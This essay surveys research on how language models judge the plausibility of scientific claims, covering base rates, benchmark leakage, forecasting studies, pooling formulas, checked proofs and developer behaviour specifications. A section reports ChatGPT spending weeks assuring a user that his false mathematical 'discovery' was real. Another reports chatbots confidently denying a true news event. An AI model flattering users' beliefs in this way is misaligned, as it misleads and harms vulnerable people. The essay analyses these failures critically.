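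The choice of questions can leak answers too. In 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 was an open question. A set of settled questions compiled in 2025 could include it only if the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another had answers that could be deduced this way. Medical claims with known outcomes have a similar problem, because researchers mostly test the promising ones. A model could look well calibrated on those and still greatly overestimate the plausibility of a preprint that nobody has followed up.

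A question's wording can also be a clue to its answer. Some researchers generate questions from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. A question about whether police will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit suggests that they did, because nobody would think to ask it in advance. Paleka and colleagues got more than 80% right on one set of yes-or-no questions made from news, using weak classifiers that did no forecasting.

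### A judge that ignores the content

As those classifiers show, every test of this kind needs to compare the model's score with that of a baseline that uses only the class. If 20% of the questions in a set have the answer yes, a baseline that always answers no is right 80% of the time. A model that is right 82% of the time has gained two percentage points by reading the questions. If the set mixes several kinds of claim, the baseline should use the rate of yes answers for each kind.

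BrainBench, a well-known test from 2024, pairs abstracts of neuroscience papers with copies in which language models have changed the results. The task is to pick the real version, and models reportedly beat human experts at it. But *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) calls the task easy, since even a small model from 2023 gets over 80% right after some extra training. A judge could pick the real abstract partly because its sentences fit together better, which takes less knowledge of the brain than predicting the result would.

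### Predicting the results of experiments

Later tests ask models to predict an experiment's result from its description. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 multiple-choice, numerical and short-answer questions based on physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025. The models tested got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. It's hard to say how much better this is than guessing, because a guess is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options and almost never on a numerical one. Leakage can't explain the low scores, since it would have raised them.

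Experts and models also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment, and the experts' ratings were a much better guide to which of their answers were right. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The experts' ratings therefore had high resolution, while the models' had almost none. If a laboratory skipped the experiments that experts rated most predictable and used their predictions instead, it would be wrong about 20% of the time. Doing the same with the models' ratings and predictions would make it wrong about 80% of the time.

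Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background facts that experts had picked from earlier papers, which raised accuracy by about 3 points. When the models wrote their own background notes, accuracy often fell. An AI system may therefore judge the preprint less accurately if it begins its answer with a long summary of the field. Stronger models have replaced the ones in this test, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the accuracy figures are dated.

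Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. It chose correctly for 52% of 1,585 pairs. After they trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers, it chose correctly for 77%.

The paper describes the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but its scoring rule makes that doubtful. Each model saw every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted contradictory answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would be right both times on only a quarter of the pairs. If GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on 30% of pairs, it must have been right on about 74% of the others to score 52% overall. The untrained model may have been fairly good at judging the pairs but lost much of its accuracy to inconsistency, as Goldberg's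 psychologists did.

Wen and colleagues also asked 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs about language models, five researchers to a pair. The researchers' majority choice was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right for 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the system's lead could be partly luck, although the scoring rule put the system at a disadvantage.

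An obvious way to guess the winner without judging the methods' content is to pick the newer one, because authors seldom publish a method that loses to older ones. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods barely changed the results. They then tested 289 other features that a language model had suggested, such as greater mathematical complexity. The system was right for 81% of pairs when a feature pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser. Judging by the feature alone would have given 100% and 0%. Class cues therefore seem to have influenced the system somewhat, but they don't account for most of its accuracy.

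In a final test, the system compared 33 unpublished ideas with existing methods and was right about 21 of them, or 64%. Most new ideas fail, so always choosing the existing method might have done as well.

Two later studies support the view that records of outcomes are what these models lack. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on recorded results matched or beat the strongest general models at picking the better idea. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments from nine research settings. Models given lessons from earlier experiments in a setting ranked new experiments there much more accurately, raising the rank correlation by 0.27. Lessons from other settings also helped. Adding lessons could improve the rankings more than switching models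 or allowing longer reasoning. The hospital comparison is consistent with these results, since the methods that had learned from the hospital's own patients did best.

### Claims that a table can settle

Most research claims take years to check, but in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) could check claims immediately by using two public tables that list the results for every design in a small family of neural networks. Language models generated claims such as "this change helps more when that setting is high", and the researchers looked up whether each was true.

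The tables also give exact base rates, which are rare in this subject. In one table, 198 of the 1,740 possible claims (11%) are true. Claims whose condition concerns the same part of the network as the change are true 27.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for other claims. When Yang and Shi asked Claude Sonnet for ten claims at a time, 79% were true. No choice of reference class could produce a rate that high, so the model was using knowledge of the content. Some of that knowledge may have been memorized, because the tables had been public for years.

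The preregistered part of the study tested whether a model could improve on this by drafting 30 claims and choosing ten in a separate step. The share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%. The main measure was excess truth, the number of true claims minus the number that a panel of other models would have expected. The researchers had calibrated the panel's probabilities against the table and allowed for the type of claim, so a model gained little by choosing a favourable type. The selection step raised excess truth by 1.77 claims per set of ten.

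A later comparison, which was not preregistered, shows how much of the benefit came from the class. The model's choices had 1.55 more excess true claims than a random choice from the same drafts, and 0.95 more than a filter based only on the type of claim. The type filter therefore accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.55, or two fifths, and the rest came from something more specific. These figures are rough because about ten recurring claims produced most of the gain. Allowing for that widens the error range for the 1.77 to 0.38–3.30.

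The model's instructions were to keep claims that it believed but that other models would doubt. When Yang and Shi separately asked the same model for probabilities, it assigned a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the claims it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had dropped. The rule in its instructions therefore doesn't explain its choices, though they were good.

In another experiment in the study, an automatic procedure adjusted how models generated claims to raise their scores from an AI judge of novelty and quality. The scores rose, but the share of true claims fell by between 46% and 68%.

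### Judging ideas by expert opinion

Many ideas have no known outcome to check against, so researchers often compare an AI judge with experts instead. In the largest such study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues had models generate hypotheses from scientists' own recent preprints and asked those scientists to rate them. They collected 25,139 sets of ratings, on scales that included novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true. Three AI judges rated the hypotheses on the same scales. None had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts on any scale, so their ratings accounted for at most 12% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The AI judges agreed with the experts most on the probability of being true.

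The AI judges scored nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while experts rated weak ideas harshly. Telling the judges to use extreme scores hardly helped. Some of this narrowness is justified, because a judge whose ratings correlate 0.35 with the right answers should spread them only about a third as widely as the answers, just as a planner should shrink an uncertain forecast towards the average. It is harder to justify clustering in the upper middle, because estimates should shrink towards the actual average for the class, and the average untested hypothesis is unlikely to be "fairly good".

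*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same habit when six models rated the novelty of machine learning ideas from 1 to 5. The models mostly answered 3 or 4 and almost never identified a 1 or a 5 correctly. On a 100-point measure of how well a model identifies each of the five levels, weighted equally, the best model scored 17. Random guessing would score about 20 if the levels were equally common, and a little less if they weren't. Yet the models' written reasons covered most of the points experts made. Schopf and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of smaller open models, recorded just as they finished reasoning. This raised the best score to 25, so the models' ratings left out some of the information they had, though apparently not much. A user who asks about the preprint may likewise learn more from the system's list of strengths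 and weaknesses than from its score.

AI judges also seem to favour text written by AI. In the study by Bao and colleagues, AI judges rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that AI judges also preferred model-written research questions in computer science, while experts preferred the questions that real papers had pursued. If novelty counts in a claim's favour, this bias could help a preprint written with a chatbot's assistance.

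Asking models to compare two ideas avoids the problem of middling scores. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers held strong opinions after discussing them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the models were statistically close to chance, with margins of error of about 10 points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

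The 77% agreement rate is weaker evidence about the researchers' judgement than it seems, because it was 53% before they discussed the proposals and Baig and colleagues removed the close calls. It is also agreement with opinions, since nobody had carried out the research. Agreement can be much higher than accuracy. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, individual experts sided with their group's majority 75% of the time, but the majority was right only 49% of the time. Even five people tossing coins would side with their own majority 69% of the time. An AI trained to match expert ratings would learn what experts find plausible, but it would learn what is true only to the extent that the experts were right, and we would need to check their judgements against outcomes to know that.

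### Forecasts of events

Forecasts can be checked against outcomes, and models have quickly become better at forecasting contests. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they were still clearly behind experts. A straight-line projection suggested that models would reach expert level shortly before May 2027.

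The best AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, sooner than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) concludes that they have probably done so on ForecastBench, a forecasting test that the institute runs.

Part of this success may come from copying. Paleka and colleagues point out that models can often find human forecasts for the same questions, in their training data or by searching. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept market prices out of the prompts and gave 12 models an archive of dated news. On 230 past events, every model did worse than the prediction market. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546, and the market had 0.498. These scores run higher than those for yes-or-no questions because most of the questions had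 several possible answers. The result doesn't contradict the one from ForecastBench, because it compares the models with a market and not with a group of superforecasters.

The same study shows that details about the case help, since access to the news archive improved every model's score. With the archive, the models' average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, while their scores stayed flat without it. News about an election arrives steadily, but a user who has just found the preprint may get no further evidence for years. Skill at forecasting events is therefore encouraging but indirect evidence of how well a model would judge a new medical claim.

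### Judging the case before seeing the rate

Forecasting also provides the best evidence on how to combine a model's judgement with a number from elsewhere. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied 4,974 questions that already had an outside forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Let g be that forecast and f the language model's. A simple way to pool them is

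pooled forecast = g + λ(f − g)

where λ is the weight on the disagreement between the two. Write d for the disagreement, f − g, and e for the outside forecast's error, g minus the outcome. Then the best weight, and the improvement in the Brier score that it gives, are

λ = −(average of d × e) / (average of d²)

improvement = (average of d × e)² / (average of d²)

The second formula depends on whether the model tends to disagree with the outside forecast in the direction that corrects it, not on the model's own accuracy. The best single model had a Brier score of 0.095, much worse than the recalibrated outside forecast's 0.076. Yet a pool of all the forecasts scored 0.073, about 3% better than the outside forecast alone. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar, but its margin of error included zero.

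The researchers then repeated the exercise after showing the models the outside forecast.

| | Model judges alone | Model sees the outside forecast first |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own Brier score | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Average gap between the two forecasts | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Improvement from pooling them | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |

Seeing the number made the models more accurate but cut the improvement they brought to the pool by 53%. According to the formula, if every model had simply moved halfway towards the outside forecast, d would have halved everywhere, the best weight would have doubled, and the improvement would have stayed the same. It fell instead, so the models must have lost some of the information in their disagreements. Tiwari and colleagues think imitation may be the cause but say their data don't prove it.

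Even after seeing the outside forecast, the models scored 0.098, worse than the forecast's own score of about 0.076, so they would have done better by copying it. The clinicians who saw a statistical rule's result for each patient likewise improved without matching the rule.

For the preprint, the base rate takes the place of the outside forecast. If the user will see only the model's own answer, the model should probably get the rate first. If a separate step will combine the rate with the model's judgement, the model should read the paper and commit to a judgement before seeing the rate. This second arrangement works well with asking for the base rate in a separate conversation, which helps keep the paper's details from distorting the rate.

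If a model gives the preprint a probability of 30%, that estimate already reflects some base rate, so multiplying its odds by the odds for the reference class would count the base rate twice. Weights fitted to past outcomes avoid this because the fitting accounts for the overlap. When there are no outcomes to fit, the system can ask the model only for the likelihood ratio of the paper's evidence and multiply the class's odds by that ratio.

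The weight a model's judgement should get depends on the forecast it is combined with. Tiwari and colleagues found that the average weight on the models fell from 0.20 for the markets and crowds with the fewest participants to 0.03 for those with the most. By analogy, the content of a claim should count for more when its base rate comes from only a few cases.

This evidence comes from four fairly small open models that couldn't search for information. Most of the outside forecasts came from markets and crowds, whose members had studied the details of each question, so these forecasts contained much more than a base rate. Only 520 questions had a purely statistical forecast. Pooling improved the score on those from 0.174 to 0.169, but the comparison of the two orders covers all the questions together. Nobody has yet run that comparison with base rates for research claims.

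### Whether published successes mislead models

Models learn about science largely from what scientists publish, and scientists publish successes more readily than failures. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that models therefore overestimate how often experiments work. In figures Lee cites from psychology, 96% of results in standard papers supported the hypothesis, compared with 44% in registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known.

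An invented example shows how this could affect the preprint. Suppose 20 of 100 repurposing claims are true, and researchers retest half of the true claims and half of the false ones. They publish all 10 successes but only 10 of the 40 failures. Anyone who learned the rate from the literature would conclude that half of such claims hold up, although only 20% are true.

It is still a hypothesis that models make this mistake. Lee proposes giving them the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and comparing their estimates of success with the results, but reports no data. The closest evidence comes from Bao and colleagues, who measured how often models hypothesize that an expected effect is absent. Scientists proposed such a hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. For 91% of the papers that did propose one, no model did. Bao and colleagues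 suggest unpublished failures as one possible cause. Another is that developers train models to please people, but models without that training didn't consistently propose more such hypotheses. In any case, a model that rarely suggests "no effect" might still give a sensible probability when asked for one.

The bias may also be smaller than expected, because models' training data includes reports of failed replications and the finding that more than 90% of drugs entering clinical trials never reach approval. But a model may quote such figures correctly and still be too generous when judging a particular paper. GPT-4o made a similar error when it judged by resemblance despite having information about how rare agriculture students were. A test would therefore have to ask for the overall rate and for judgements of individual claims separately.

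If the bias exists and is fairly uniform, it is a calibration error, and someone with a record of outcomes could correct it without making the model worse at telling good claims from bad. Records of failures might also make the model better at this. Lee cites a study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a model's training data made its predictions of reactions more accurate. Lee also predicts, again without a test, that showing a model only related successes would make its estimates worse than showing it nothing. For drug claims, trial registries are a better source of failures than journals, because they list many trials before anyone knows the result, and those that fail stay on record even if nobody writes them up.

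## How deployed chatbots have judged surprising claims

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the claims and scored every answer. In everyday use, people ask chatbots about whatever they have just heard or thought of, and the public mostly learns about the answers that went badly wrong. Two well-documented cases involve opposite errors. In one, chatbots denied a true report about Venezuela, and in the other, ChatGPT spent three weeks encouraging a false discovery in mathematics.

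### A true report that chatbots denied

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). ChatGPT also blamed the user's "confusion" on sensational headlines and social media misinformation, Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity, an AI search service, denied the capture too. Claude first replied that it had no such information, then searched the web and corrected itself.

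The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, so the model would have had no record of the raid whether or not it happened. The missing record therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was no evidence against the report. A low starting probability was still reasonable, because the United States rarely seizes foreign presidents. ChatGPT could fairly have answered, "I have no record of this, and it would be very unusual."

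The question was also evidence that the capture had happened. Suppose the probability of such a capture since the cutoff was 1 in 10,000, and people are 1,000 times as likely to ask about one if it has happened as if it hasn't. The question then raises the probability to about 9%. The ratio would be lower if a false rumour were circulating, since that would also prompt questions. But even a 1% probability would justify a search that takes a few seconds.

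The Tow Center, the research group behind the *CJR* article, put the same question to ChatGPT two days later. This time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model so quickly, so *CJR* blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching is slow and expensive, and chatbot companies use automated systems to decide which questions need it. OpenAI may instead have patched the problem, as Marcus suspected after getting correct answers within a couple of hours. Either way, ChatGPT needed to search on the first day and didn't. Marcus is right that language models on their own are inevitably stuck in the past, but a chatbot that can search is not limited to what its model learned in training.

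Perplexity's failure is more relevant to reference classes. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that it used less computation on the answer. If so, the system classified the question before gathering evidence, then gathered less because of that classification. Such a mistake is hard to correct, because the system checks claims least carefully when it has already classified them as doubtful. It would be better to search more when a claim is improbable but important.

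The case is weak evidence about how ChatGPT judges plausibility. It may have denied the raid because the event seemed unlikely, or because it treated its training data as complete. A researcher could test this by turning search off and asking it about routine events after its training cutoff, such as the result of a minor by-election. If it denied those too, the raid's seeming unlikely would not explain the denial. The case also differs from that of the preprint, because once newspapers had reported the capture, it was no longer a new claim for any system that could look it up, whereas no search would settle whether the drug works.

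### A discovery that ChatGPT encouraged

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter from the Toronto area, came to believe while talking to ChatGPT that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory that could be used to break encryption and levitate objects. Hill and Freedman (2025) reported in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* that he spent nearly 300 hours in the conversation over about three weeks. Brooks kept asking whether the theory was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him that it was. He warned cybersecurity agencies about it, and his health, work and family life suffered.

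Brooks and ChatGPT had named the theory "chronoarithmics". According to Futurism, when Brooks accidentally typed "chromoarithmics", ChatGPT adopted the new spelling without comment, which shows how little it was checking.

Brooks began to doubt the theory when nobody answered his warnings. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he then described it to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him it wasn't possible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it replied that none of it was real. Brooks said he had no history of mental health problems before this and had suicidal thoughts afterwards. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that he is now suing OpenAI.

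Brooks was right to ask whether the theory was real, but the chatbot couldn't help him find out. If a chatbot reassures nearly everyone, it is about as likely to reassure someone with a false theory as someone with a true one, so its reassurance has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Asking again in the same conversation adds almost nothing, because each answer builds on the earlier ones.

Gemini gave the right verdict, but it may have judged the class of claim rather than the theory itself. The start of its reply, which Futurism quotes, called the scenario "a powerful demonstration" of what a language model can do. That puts the theory in the class of convincing stories written by chatbots, which a model could do without finding an error in the mathematics. This was a sensible starting point for judging a claim that a chatbot had helped to discover levitation, but the same reply would have been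 wrong if the user had a correct proof.

In a passage that Longreads quotes, the *New York Times* attributed the difference between the chatbots to Gemini coming to the story fresh. Brooks presented the whole scenario in his first message to Gemini, whereas he and ChatGPT had built it up piece by piece. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changed both the model and the conversation. A better test would give each model the finished theory in a new conversation and, separately, the full three-week history.

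Making chatbots more sceptical in general would reduce errors like the one in the Brooks case but increase errors like the one in the Maduro case. Making them more trusting would do the opposite, so neither case justifies a general change. A search would have corrected the Maduro error, and a fresh look at the theory might have corrected the Brooks error. Both checks would help a chatbot tell true claims from false ones.

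We also can't tell from the two cases which error is more common. A chatbot that correctly dismisses a false rumour doesn't make the news, and with so many users, even a very rare failure will produce a steady stream of cases. To estimate the rates, someone would have to draw a random sample of conversations about surprising claims, find out which claims were true, and count both kinds of error.

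### Telling people about the poor record of such claims

Brooks's experience was common enough that in September 2025 a writer called eggsyntax published advice for people in his position, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, on the discussion site LessWrong. Eggsyntax tells readers to start from the fact that many more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs with a chatbot's help, and that most new scientific ideas are wrong anyway.

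The post lists signs that a reader may belong to this class: the chatbot confirmed the breakthrough in a long conversation or with its memory turned on, the reader has never published peer-reviewed research in the field, and the theory combines several fields and uses words such as "recursive", "fractal" and "quantum". These signs mostly help identify the class, and they tend to occur together, so anyone judging a claim shouldn't count each one as separate evidence.

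It then sets out three steps:

1. Give a written summary to a leading model that has no memory of the project, without saying whose work it is. Decide beforehand how much weight to put on the answer.
2. State a specific, testable hypothesis, publish a prediction in advance, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest, clearest version possible, link to the evidence, and politely ask other people for feedback.

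The first step removes two likely causes of ChatGPT's error with Brooks: the long conversation and the cues about what the user hoped to hear. Deciding in advance how much the answer will count also makes it harder to explain away a bad one. However, the suggested prompt introduces the unfavourable class before the work itself, by mentioning that some people have been fooled into thinking they are doing novel research. This could make the model's verdict less independent of the base rate, as with the forecasting models that were given an outside forecast first.

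The post doesn't give a figure for the base rate, and nobody seems to have measured one. Suppose that one claim in 1,000 is real, and that a fresh model approves 80% of the real ones and 10% of the others. A claim that passes this first step has only a 0.8% chance of being real. If it then passes an experiment with a likelihood ratio of 16, the same as the preprint's significant result, the probability rises to about 11%. A second independent experiment raises it to 67%. This fits the post's warning that a claim has a good chance of being wrong even after passing the first two steps.

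One objection is that such advice discourages people doing sound work. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, argued that its second step sets unrealistic standards for what counts as science. Scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build equipment, and explain existing results, and they often leave the experiments to others. Steiner worried that readers would feel threatened or excluded. The author agreed with most of this but feared that if the post admitted exceptions, people who had been fooled would assume the exceptions applied to them.

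With the invented figures, if 10,000 people took the first step, ten would have a real discovery. The fresh model would wrongly reject two of those ten and correctly reject 8,991 of the other 9,990. Rejecting that many false claims seems worth losing two discoveries, unless those two are very valuable. The people who take a warning most seriously may also be the careful ones, who are more likely than average to be right.

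The damage from a rejection depends largely on whether the model names an error. If it does, someone with a sound idea can correct the error or show that the model misread the work. If the model's only reason is that such claims are nearly always false, nobody can act on the answer. The post suggests asking the new model how to address the problems it finds, but warns that a long conversation with that model could go wrong in the same way. An addendum says that a chatbot's involvement is not in itself a reason to dismiss an idea, because an idea's validity depends on its content.

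A footnote in the post says that the second step doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics, where people need feedback from another source. A proof-checking program can now provide this feedback for some mathematical claims.

### Famous problems and checked proofs

Mathematicians have long received more claimed solutions to famous problems than they could read. In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a guide to sorting them, *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*. The signs include failing to build on earlier work, conflicting with a known impossibility result without mentioning it, and not using TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics.

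Typesetting has no direct bearing on whether a proof is correct, but it was a useful class cue because people who knew the field nearly always used TeX, while many outsiders did not. A conflict with an impossibility result, however, concerns the proof's content and counts against it no matter who wrote it.

Language models have made a professional appearance a much less useful sign that a paper is correct. A chatbot can typeset a false proof perfectly and add a respectable list of references. If 90% of correct papers and 60% of wrong ones look professional, a professional appearance has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

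AI systems have solved problems of the kind that once attracted mostly failed attempts. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes. According to the researcher Sophie Huiberts, the proof passed the checker Lean.

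These successes don't show that the average claim to have solved a famous problem is now more likely to be true. The number of true claims has gone up, but anyone with a chatbot can also produce a false one in minutes, so the base rate could have risen or fallen. It probably also varies a great deal with where the claims are collected. A rate from 2008 and a rate based on the results OpenAI chose to announce are therefore both poor starting points. A language model trained before these proofs may also apply the old rate to a report of a new proof, much as ChatGPT relied on old information about Venezuela.

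"Has a checked proof" is a better class because the share of its claims that are true depends much less on who is making claims and how many they make. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the announced claim. In the invented example below, half of all true claims come with a checked proof. One in 1,000 false claims also has one, because the checker verified a different statement from the one announced. If a competent reader confirms that the statements match, the share of false claims that pass falls to one in 100,000.

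| Share of claims that are true | Professional-looking paper | Checked proof | Checked proof, statement confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 98% | 99.98% |

The answer depends almost entirely on the base rate in the first column of results, but in the last column a hundredfold difference in the base rate changes the answer by about two percentage points. People who disagree about how often famous problems get solved can therefore agree about a particular proof once someone has compared the statements. Conspicuous facts that override a formula, such as Professor X's broken leg, work the same way, but most of them are much harder to recognise than a checked proof.

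The Navier–Stokes results show why the exact statement of a claim matters. OpenAI's proof showed that a fluid's speeds can become infinite when an outside force is allowed to act on it. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can also happen without an outside force, as Terence Tao described in a post that month. "AI has solved Navier–Stokes" could refer to either result, but the first doesn't imply the second.

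The absence of a checked proof is weaker evidence than the presence of one, at least for now. If half of true claims have a checked proof and almost no false claims do, not having one only halves the odds that a claim is true. If formal proofs became easy enough to produce that 95% of true claims had one, not having one would divide those odds by about 20. A judge will need to keep revising that ratio as the tools improve.

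A checker also can't establish whether a result is new or important, who deserves credit for it, or whether its authors understand it. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under experimental rules for the 2027 conference, authors may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

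These rules could change the reference class even though they don't verify any proofs. An author who submits a careless paper now does so publicly, uses one of only five places, and has to record an explanation. If the rules deter more careless authors than careful ones, the share of correct submissions will rise. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences. The rules haven't obviously reduced the total, though there might have been many more submissions without them.

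None of this helps much with the drug preprint, because no program can check whether a drug works in patients. The nearest equivalent is a large trial with a published plan, which takes years and can still give the wrong answer.

### What developers want their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, says that Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and engage critically with speculative ideas instead of offering "empty validation". The document also treats deliberately vague answers,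 given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as a failure of honesty.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 and announced them in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

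*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage relevant to cases like Brooks's. In it, OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. OpenAI also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should instead raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, and leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz sees the Spec as rules and principles for action, whereas the constitution emphasizes character. Mowshowitz also considers the new version of the Spec similar in philosophy and practice to the old one.

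| Topic | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Express no more and no less confidence than the model has | Be truthful about what the model is uncertain about |
| Evidence | Follow evidence and sound reasoning, even against official bodies | Raise relevant information that the user may have overlooked |
| Unconventional claims | Engage critically, without empty validation | Don't seek immediate approval, and leave the decision to the user |

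By either standard, ChatGPT should have told WIRED that it didn't know about the raid, and should have told Brooks that his theory had no support. The documents differ more on what to do when a claim conflicts with established opinion. Anthropic's explicitly allows Claude to disagree with that opinion. This helps if Claude's reasons for disagreeing are usually good, but people who were free to override a formula mostly made their predictions worse. The only way to find out whether Claude does better is to record when it disagrees with experts and who turns out to be right.

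Honesty about uncertainty also doesn't determine how uncertain a model should be. Two systems could give the preprint probabilities of 14% and 62%, and both could be reporting their uncertainty truthfully. Calibration is a stricter standard, but it has to be measured over a set of claims, and the constitution's definition doesn't specify which set. The model therefore still has to use its own judgement to choose a reference class.

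According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's new Spec includes a section on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. Brooks's three weeks of messages showed very clearly what he hoped was true, but they added almost no evidence that it was. A long history like this helps a model understand what a user intends, but the model needs to largely disregard it when judging whether the user's claims are true.

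An Anthropic spokesperson said that, in response to delusional conversations, the company was trying to make Claude more critical of users' theories and readier to voice concern about mood changes or signs of grandiosity, according to the article that Longreads quotes. Those signs may be good reasons to worry about the user, but they are weaker evidence that the theory is wrong, because someone who had really solved a famous problem would be excited too.

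The constitution contains an exercise that could help, although Askell and colleagues apply it to people's intentions, not the truth of their claims. Claude imagines 1,000 users sending the same message and looks for the best single way to respond to all of them. Suppose 1,000 people each say they have found a way to break a standard form of encryption, and one of them is right. Telling everyone they are wrong would mislead that person, while encouraging everyone would mislead the other 999. A model could instead tell everyone that very few such claims are correct and suggest trying the method on a message that someone else has encrypted. The person with a working method could then prove it, and the others would have a good chance of finding out within a day that theirs doesn't work.
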